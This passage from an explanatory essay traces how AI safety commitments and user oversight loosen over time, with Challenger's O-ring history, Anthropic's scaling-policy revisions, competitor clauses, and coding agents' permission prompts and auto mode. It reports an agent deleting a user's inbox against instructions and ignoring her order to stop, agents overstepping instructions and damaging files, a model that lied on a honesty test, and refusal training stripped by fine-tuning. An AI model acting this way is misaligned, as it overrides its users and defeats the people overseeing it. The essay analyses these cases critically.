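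Meta asked websites to remove the files but could not retrieve the copies. Within weeks, programmers had the smaller versions running on laptops, and a Stanford team had turned one into a usable chatbot for less than $600. In June two U.S. senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had assessed the risks of sharing the model so widely.

In July Meta released Llama 2 openly and allowed most companies to use it commercially. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users, including Meta's largest rivals, needed a separate license. The leak probably made this choice easier, since it had shown how much outsiders could do with the weights and no obvious disaster had followed. But Llama 2 was a new model, and Meta could still have kept it closed. Meta itself cited more than 100,000 requests for access to the first version.

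Zuckerberg made a general argument for open models in July 2024 in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay that accompanied Llama 3.1. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. Giving models away would cost Meta little because it did not sell access to them. He expected open models to be safer because more people could inspect them, and he thought that large institutions running them could hold off attackers who had less computing power. He wrote that withholding weights from China would not work because its spies could steal a model that fits on a thumb drive.

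That was a deliberate policy, but in an interview that April Zuckerberg had said he was not committed to releasing everything, and that Meta would hold back a model if its abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible.

### Meta's closed models and its partial return

Llama 4 disappointed many developers, and Zuckerberg hired a new team to build what he called superintelligence. He then hinted in the summer of 2025 that Meta might release less. In April 2026, about two years after he had left himself the option to stop releasing models openly, the team launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* describes this as a departure from the earlier strategy. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that Meta cited safety concerns for withholding the weights.

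In August, Zuckerberg published another long essay in favor of openness, which warned against leaving superintelligence under the control of a few companies or governments (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, on the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that the company planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, but Zuckerberg promised only to "resume releasing some open source models" (Fox Business, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*). Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 three weeks later and would not say whether it would open that model (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

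In October Meta launched its strongest model, Muse Wonder, as a closed model, and a few days later released the weights of Muse Spark Open. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the open model had extra safety training and met the company's thresholds for release. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks the open model was most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with that training added. By then Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, was saying that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, as reported by Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

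One of the commercial reasons from 2024 has also weakened. Meta now offers developers its models through its own service, and Lambert reports that companies earning more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement to use Muse Spark Open in products. So Meta has more to lose by giving its best model away than it did with Llama 3.1.

### How the strongest open-weight models came to be Chinese

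In 2023 Meta's Llama was the usual starting point for open models, including some Chinese ones. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek kept improving their own models and publishing the weights, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their best models closed and Meta fell behind, then stopped releasing weights. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that would have been ahead of the best Western one in October if Muse Spark Open and a model from the American company Reflection had not been released. He ranks Muse Spark Open behind Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.3.

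The Chinese companies had practical reasons to publish their models' weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it introduced Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines. It also gives a little-known developer customers and a reputation abroad that it could not easily buy.

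Open models remain about four months behind closed ones, according to Mozilla. For many dangers, that lag is not much protection, since a closed model's most dangerous abilities would be available to everyone within half a year, without the developer's safeguards.

### The argument over a ban

The Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open models after Kimi K3 appeared. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging it not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). They argued that open models improve safety and security, speed up innovation and let countries run their own AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers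 can study and modify them more freely than closed ones.

Amodei also opposed a ban but disputed the letter's claims about safety. In a post for Anthropic, he argued that broad access could help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn common materials into a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a defense takes years. He wanted rigorous tests before release to settle such questions.

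Safety training does little to address his worry, because users can undo it. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed almost all the refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. A company that sells access can at least watch for such attempts and close accounts. The better reply is that an open model is dangerous only if it adds to what attackers can already do, and most models have added little. But each release can add to what attackers can already do, so the next model is judged against a higher baseline.

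Everyone in the dispute had money at stake. Forlini (2026), *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that companies building products on other people's models want cheap ones. Closed developers gain if the government restricts free competing models, so critics accuse them of using safety rules to protect their business. These motives don't show which side is right about biology. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

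### Who decided

OpenAI's leaders decided to keep their strongest models closed. They had the authority to do so, Sutskever foresaw the change in a 2016 email, and the charter announced the direction two years later. They knew that they could release models openly, because they had released GPT-2 and discussed opening a model like GPT-3, and gpt-oss shows that they still had that option. However, the 2016 email and its one-word reply were not a vote, and the founders could hardly have foreseen that competition would matter more than safety by 2023. The charter is better evidence of a decision because OpenAI published it as policy. Its leaders then decided case by case when to withhold a model and on what grounds. Without a published rule, an outsider who answers one reason for secrecy may be given a different one at the next release.

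Nobody with authority at Meta decided to release the first LLaMA to the public. Zuckerberg deliberately chose to open Llama 3.1. He publicly weighed the case for a closed model in a 2024 essay and was free to choose one. Meta also chose to keep Muse Spark closed, though it first explained this as a judgment about that one model and only later described a general practice. Developers who had taken the 2024 essay as a promise did not get the open successor they expected, but they could still use the existing Llama models.

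The Chinese lead in open models came from separate decisions by two groups of companies. American companies withheld their best models for their own reasons, and Chinese companies published theirs to win users. Neither group controlled the combined result, and several American executives plainly disliked it. OpenAI and Meta have since tried to change it by releasing open models of their own, which adds to the number of capable models that nobody can withdraw.

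## How safety rules loosen one exception at a time

The fixed limit that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss came from its own safety framework, which the company can rewrite. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all revised their frameworks. Some revisions fixed rules that worked badly, while others dropped protections that had become burdensome, and outsiders often can't tell the two apart. NASA's engineers had similar trouble in the early 1980s, when they kept revising their judgment of how much damage a rubber seal could safely take.

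### The O-rings of the space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters. Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings about 0.28 inches thick. The second ring was a backup for the first. Thiokol's designers had not expected hot gas to damage either one.

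In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why NASA and Thiokol went on flying with a seal that they knew was burning. She found that they repeated the same five steps:

1. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as a burned ring.
2. They officially acknowledged that the risk was higher than they had thought.
3. They reviewed the evidence.
4. They officially accepted the risk.
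5. The shuttle flew.

If the shuttle came back safely, the flight became further evidence that the damage was acceptable. Engineers then compared the next damaged ring with the ones they had already accepted, and no longer with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Four flights show how far the standard moved:

| Launch | What engineers found afterwards | Why they accepted it |
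|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | One first ring had eroded by 0.053 inches | They put it down mainly to gaps in the insulating putty |
| February 1984 | Two first rings had eroded by about 0.04 inches | In a laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed at three times the normal pressure |
| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, with the joints at 53°F, soot had passed the first ring in two joints | The second rings had held, and the cold was a record for Florida |
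| April 1985 | At the nozzle, the first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the second had begun to erode | They blamed a faulty installation that a leak test had missed |

Each explanation was reasonable by itself. But the engineers went from excusing a shallow burn on one ring in 1981 to excusing, by 1985, a joint whose first ring had failed completely. They also kept relying on the second ring after December 1982, when NASA formally stopped counting it as a dependable backup because the joint could open slightly under pressure. After the April 1985 flight, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight that followed.

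The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected in particular to what NASA had concluded from the laboratory test. NASA had reasoned that the rings had a safety factor of three because a ring failed only when it burned three times as deeply as it had in flight. Feynman answered that engineers use that term for a part that suffers no damage under the expected load. The rings "were not designed to erode", so any erosion meant nobody understood what was happening in the joint.

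On the evening before the launch, the forecast meant the joints would be near 30°F. Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature they had experience with. Mulloy and a colleague challenged the evidence, which looked weak because the engineers' charts left out the flights without damage and gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. When the commission later included the missing flights, it found that rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. The senior NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection.

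Vaughan concluded that the managers broke no rules. They demanded data before stopping a flight, as they had for years, and treated the cold as one more risk within a range they had learned to accept.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan blamed culture for what was really an exercise of power, since managers with a schedule to keep had overruled the people who understood the seal. Some of those people did not think the damage was normal. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in July 1985 of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan correctly points out that the engineers who objected in January had helped to justify earlier flights, but this explains the flights of 1984 better than the last one. The last launch was a large step, more than 20 degrees colder than any before it, and management had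 to give something like a direct order to get past the engineers.

Hindsight is also a problem, because a historian who starts from an accident will find earlier warnings that were accepted, and NASA accepted many other flaws that never hurt anyone. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia did find that NASA had similarly come to accept foam breaking off the fuel tank. But Vaughan worked with that board, so its agreement with her is not fully independent.

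Drift explains how NASA came to regard burned O-rings as routine, and pressure explains why it launched Challenger that morning. Applying the four questions shows that, before each earlier flight, officials decided only whether that flight could go ahead, and nobody decided that the shuttle should routinely fly with burning O-rings.

### The arithmetic of a moving baseline

Damage can grow like this even under a strict rule, if the rule compares each step only with the one before. Suppose that a company allows each new release to be at most 5 percent riskier than the last. After n releases that use the whole allowance,

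risk = starting risk × 1.05ⁿ.

After 14 releases the risk has roughly doubled, to 1.98 times the original. After 48 it is ten times the original, even though every release has complied with the rule. Tightening the allowance to 1 percent only delays the doubling until the 70th release.

Imprecise tests make gradual growth in risk harder to see. Suppose each release is 5 percent riskier than the last, and testers can't detect a difference smaller than 10 percent. If they compare each release only with the previous one, they will sincerely report every time that nothing has changed. They would notice the growth much sooner by comparing against a fixed baseline, since the fifth release is already 28 percent riskier than the starting point.

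The doubling happens only if most releases increase the risk. If half the releases were 5 percent riskier and the other half 5 percent safer, the risk after 14 would be about 2 percent lower than at the start. A rule that permits small increases is therefore fairly harmless until something, such as a launch schedule or a competitor, creates steady pressure to accept more risk.

Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe to within 5 percent. AI companies have written their safety rules mostly in words rather than numbers, and they have changed both the wording of those rules and their models.

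### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a safety framework. The policy sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, and each higher level required stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models reached a level before the required safeguards were ready. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

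The 2023 text had a narrow escape clause. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing toward a catastrophe that AI could help prevent, but would do so only after consulting governments. A footnote ruled out using other companies' language models as the baseline for Anthropic's own, to avoid "a race to the bottom".

Anthropic then revised the policy eight times in less than two years, from October 2024 to July 2026. The main changes went in both directions:

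| Version | Looser | Stricter or new |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Six months between full evaluations instead of three; no fixed safety margin in the tests; safeguards could drop if a rival lacked them | A threshold for models that speed up AI research; reports on each model's abilities and safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to write the next level's tests in advance | A second threshold for help with weapons |
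| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause regardless of what rivals do | Regular risk reports, a public roadmap of safety goals, outside review in some cases |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Narrower definition of automated AI research; fewer staff see the full risk reports | The trust that elects most of the board can demand an outside review; Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted something |

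Some of the early changes look minor. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that one round of evaluations finished three days late and that the extra time improved the tests. The company then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that teams would not have to rush. Frequent deadlines probably did get in the way of careful testing, but a three-day delay is weak support for adding three months. The company also kept a rule requiring new tests whenever a model's effective computing power increases by a large enough amount, regardless of the date.

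The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic narrowed its security standard for the third safety level eight days before applying that level to a new model, Claude Opus 4. It argued that the danger with weapons came from large numbers of users getting around the model's safeguards, and that the few employees who might steal the model added little to that danger. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic reached it just as the standard was about to apply, when a company has the most to gain from a lower one.

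The promise to pause remained in the policy throughout these changes. The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still describe the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company planned to do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The stricter measures became recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its remaining promises to delay the most powerful models depend on competitors. Anthropic will hold such a model back if it is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if all its serious competitors have strong safeguards and it has yet to match them. If it wants to proceed largely because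 other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the trust must both approve.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- The thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the danger was low, but the tests were too crude to show that it was high. Slower laboratory studies ended after more powerful models had come out.
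- The American government had become more interested in competing on AI than in regulating it.
- One company might not be able to provide the safeguards for the later levels. RAND, a research organization, had described the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it considered defining the later levels so that they would be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

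Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a further reason, saying that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher reports this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had given in to the pressure. His argument is serious, because staff have a reason to find a test result ambiguous when it could cost their company billions, and a softer rule might get more honest answers. But those answers are worth less if the company no longer has to act on them.

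Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" as a reason in a statement to Business Insider. Gallagher recounts that Jared Kaplan told Time the company could not make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word by withdrawing its promise to pause. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy with its board's approval. But a promise to pause is useful mainly when rivals keep going, because a company gives up little by stopping when everyone else does. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had led to a pause, and wrote in the new version that the situation it feared, with careful developers pausing while careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen".

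In October 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's record by citing its decisions to hold back its Mythos model for four months and to turn away companies under Chinese control (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He calls the company's strategy a "race to the top", meaning that it sets an example other companies come under pressure to copy. The strategy has worked to some extent, since OpenAI and Google adopted their own frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one.

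A month later, Amodei added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable" but that the industry should slow down. Anthropic had by then delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*, 2026). Amodei might extend the delay if the company had not made enough progress by January (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Anthropic's shares jumped on the news (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026).

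These delays are good evidence that Anthropic will still give up time and revenue for safety. The softer goals in its roadmap have had some effect as well. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built a system for finding holes in its own safeguards almost three months ahead of schedule. But none of this restores the commitment Anthropic made in 2023 to pause under conditions that an outsider could look up. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that its remaining promises do not cover. Its leaders now decide each time whether to pause and for how long. The company may yet write some of this down, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that it plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by that date.

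### Clauses tied to competitors

Anthropic dropped its rule against using rivals as a baseline well before it dropped the promise to pause. In October 2024 it added a clause to its safety policy that allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its addition to the risk would then be "small". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for the British research group Centre for the Governance of AI, traces this history. Anthropic's list of the most notable changes in that version of the policy does not mention the clause.

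OpenAI and Google followed a similar path, starting with frameworks that had no such clause. OpenAI added one in April 2025 that lets it adjust its safeguards if another company releases a highly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other company's. Google wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them. It removed that sentence in September but still allows weaker security for a model if similar public models have weaker security. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of 13 organizations with frameworks explicitly or implicitly measure risk against their competitors' models.

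The argument for these clauses is sensible, but Williams and colleagues reply that it holds only under conditions that often fail. The argument is that if a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second company that refuses the same help will inconvenience honest customers and may prevent very little harm. For this to hold, the terrorist has to know which model is dangerous, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. For harms that rise with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, a second careless company adds to the total even if the first is just as bad. A company also has to judge its rival's abilities and safeguards from outside, when it often has trouble judging its own.

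Risks that a model might escape its developer's control add up as well. Williams and colleagues suppose that one such model has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of control, so that two models roughly double it. If ten companies each released one, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one model would escape control would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096,

or almost 10 percent. Each company could truthfully describe its own contribution as 1 percent.

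Williams and colleagues foresee two ways standards could fall. One company might abandon a safeguard and the rest might quickly follow. Or there could be a "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases in risk "go unnoticed, but accumulate over time". They analyzed what the wording of the policies permits, not what companies have done under it.

OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other company would limit how far standards fall. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards to just above those of the weakest rival, a second company with the same clause would have no reason to go lower. Standards would stop falling near the level of the least careful developer. But that developer might have no safety framework at all, and a new developer with even weaker safeguards would allow companies with the clause to lower theirs again.

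The brief also compares the argument to the case of a worker who gets cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could say that its own precautions would have made no difference. Some courts would hold all five operators liable anyway.

### Rules that companies decided did not apply

A company can also loosen a rule without changing its text, by deciding that the rule does not cover the product it wants to release. Gallagher describes three such cases, two of them from February 2026.

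OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "High" for hacking ability. The Midas Project argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating also required safeguards against the model itself acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement was meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for that ability, so under its interpretation the requirement depends on a finding it cannot reliably make. The critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler thought the original wording was clear.

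Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a demanding reasoning test, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for a new risk evaluation after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson said the existing evaluation applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 model, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Midas Project infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, which seems likely.

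In the clearest case, xAI published a framework in August 2025 under which it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 percent of the time, just under the limit.

The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules and picked these cases to make a point, so they can't show how often companies break or bend their frameworks. They do show that the company that wants to launch a model also decides what its own rule means. An exception can become a precedent, as a burned O-ring did at NASA. After releasing one coding model over the limit, xAI would find it awkward to hold back the next one.

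### Learning, pressure and drift

A company may relax a safety rule because it has learned that the rule was badly written, because it is yielding to pressure, or because it is making a series of changes without anyone checking what they add up to. The new text can be identical in all three cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the company's reasons, the timing of the change, and what the company compared the new rule with.

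A company that loosens a rule because it has learned something can give a reason that would hold even if the old rule were easy to follow. In 2023 Anthropic treated early signs that a model could copy itself as grounds for stricter safeguards. It later concluded that such abilities were not dangerous enough at that level to require those safeguards, and decided they should lead to further testing instead. In the same revision it added a threshold for the ability to do AI research, which it had come to consider more worrying. Learning is the more likely explanation because Anthropic tightened one rule as it relaxed another, though an outsider can't be sure.

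Anthropic acknowledged that competition and weak regulation pushed it to make the February 2026 rewrite. It had also learned from experience, mainly that its thresholds were hard to apply, but that alone didn't require it to drop the promise, because it could have paused whenever it was unsure.

Drift is the hardest to identify, partly because it involves nobody comparing the current rule with the original. The best candidate is Anthropic's definition of automated AI research. In February 2026 the company set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April it specified that this meant progress in AI's abilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that a model would not count if progress stayed at a constant rate, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Both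 changes made the threshold harder to cross. Earlier that year, Anthropic had written that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that a similar threshold in its old policy had been crossed.

Anthropic can fairly answer that the threshold is meant to catch the moment when AI starts to improve itself at an accelerating rate, not steady progress. It also published both changes with its reasons, which NASA's managers did not do for the public. But its policy requires it to record how each version differs from the one before, so the baseline for judging the rules moves with each revision. A reader who checks every entry in that record will see a series of small clarifications, and has to go back to the 2023 text to see how much they and the earlier changes add up to.

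### Who decided the total change

Anthropic's board had to approve every new version of the policy after consulting the trust, but there is no sign that it considered where the revisions of 2024 and 2025 were leading. Those revisions had limited aims, such as better tests or a clearer standard. The board also approved the clause on competitors for a limited purpose, but that clause turned out to be the most important change, because in 2026 the same reasoning became the basis of the whole policy.

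In the February 2026 rewrite, by contrast, Anthropic deliberately decided to stop promising a unilateral pause. It compared its results with what it had hoped for in 2023, explained what it was giving up, and considered at least one alternative. It could have kept the promise, since by its own account no rival had yet forced it to do otherwise.

Nobody decided how far safety standards would move across the industry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with safety frameworks. Eight had conditions under which they would halt development, and all 12 had provisions for changing the framework. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but largely lets them decide the content. Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to satisfy that law, as Gallagher reports, so the promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy remained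 voluntary. Each company can still justify lowering its safeguards by pointing to another company, and none is accountable for the overall standard that results.

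## How users hand more control to AI agents

Like companies, people who use AI agents loosen safety rules a little at a time. They have to decide how much an agent may do without asking, and they usually decide while busy with something else. The best evidence comes from coding agents, because programmers use them so heavily. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

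### From one approval to none

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked the user for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. A busy programmer might see dozens or hundreds of these permission prompts a day. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey that followed, 33.6 percent of respondents said they had become less careful about prompts over time, and 20.6 percent said they approved them by default.

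A user who tires of permission prompts can approve a whole class of actions by clicking "don't ask again" or writing a standing rule. They can also switch off nearly all the checks with an option that Anthropic named "dangerously-skip-permissions". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes similar choices in rival coding agents and warns that "always allow" rules silently widen what the user trusts. A sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the agent can act freely, is a safer way to reduce prompts. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent, but a sandbox works only if someone sets it up correctly.

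Approving a class of actions can allow much more than the user expects. Someone who is tired of approving Python scripts may allow every command that starts with "python". But a Python script can do almost anything its user can do, including deleting files, so this rule gives the agent nearly unlimited permission. Even a single approval can allow more than the user realizes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorizes whatever the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and prompts that didn't make a command's effect clear played a part in 31. These reports help explain how the damage happened but not how often it happens, because people don't report sessions that go well.

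Reading every prompt carefully would not solve the problem either. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. For instance, an agent might read a customer list and later email a supplier. Each step looks harmless, but together they could leak the list.

### How habits change with experience

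Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzed millions of interactions to measure how much freedom people give agents. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of their sessions. The share rose gradually to more than 40 percent by 750 sessions.

Some of the rise occurred because new users began with manual approval and could hardly move toward more of it. Some may also have occurred because only heavy users remained in the sample at high session counts, and they may have been readier to trust the agent from the beginning. The comparison covered people who had signed up since September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day.

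Anthropic also measured the length of turns, the periods between Claude Code starting work and stopping. Most turns are short, and the median hardly changed from about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

This growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. If better models had been the only cause, the longest turns should have lengthened suddenly at each release. Anthropic concluded that other causes probably contributed, such as users trusting the agent more and giving it more ambitious tasks. Companies do much of their safety testing just before they release a model, so the same model can gradually gain more freedom afterward without anyone reviewing the change.

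The inference is reasonable but not certain. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average and people take time to switch models, both of which would make a jump from a new model look more gradual. The longest turns also got somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to ordinary work. The three months of growth are good evidence that autonomy can increase without a new model, but not that it will keep increasing.

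Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each action beforehand, so they rarely need to step in, while experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong. This may well be better supervision, because someone following the whole task can notice a mistake that no single prompt would reveal. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32 percent of cases, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical context.

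But Anthropic counted interruptions per turn, not per action. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new user's turn contains 20 actions and an experienced user's contains 40. The new user would then interrupt once every 400 actions, and the experienced user once every 444. The experienced user would be interrupting slightly less often per action, after also giving up most of the approvals.

A user's interruption can also come too late. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

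### Trust built on past success

Better performance justifies some of this extra trust. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that companies and their customers mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes and endorses his argument, which applies Vaughan's theory of the Challenger accident to AI. Rehberger observes that models do not follow instructions consistently, yet companies increasingly let them take actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies and their customers loosen or drop human checks because "it worked last time". He is especially concerned about prompt injection,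 in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose that an agent does serious damage once in 2,000 sessions. The chance that a user gets through 750 sessions without seeing any is

(1 − 1/2,000)⁷⁵⁰ = 0.69.

Of 100,000 such users, about 31,000 would have suffered serious damage, while the other 69,000 would have found the agent safe. Past success is even weaker evidence of safety from prompt injection, because an attacker can wait until people have become less careful.

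The comparison with NASA is imperfect, since its engineers saw burned O-rings and explained them away, while most of these users have seen no damage and are generalizing from too little experience. A user's confidence is a poor measure of whether agents are dangerous, though this doesn't mean that they are. A better way to measure the danger is to plant dangerous actions and count how many get through.

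### People against an automated check

Anthropic did this before changing how Claude Code asks for permission. In March 2026 it introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. At first, users had to turn it on themselves. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* recommended it mainly to people who would otherwise skip all checks. In a test on 52 real cases of Claude overstepping its instructions, auto mode missed 17 percent. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed each action.

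By summer, few users seemed to be doing that. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on August 7, gave these figures:

- Users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, compared with the 93 percent that Anthropic had reported in March.
- As of June, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Nearly all of them had allowed every command, or something equivalent to that. The share with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.
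- A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks.

The approval rate does not prove that people were careless. If 97 of every 100 actions are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97. Anthropic noted, by contrast, that users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting a task. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety.

The experiment is more informative. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew was a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous actually ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode. Its published totals imply the following breakdown:

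| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89 percent. People added little as a second check, rejecting only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain that decline, but testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

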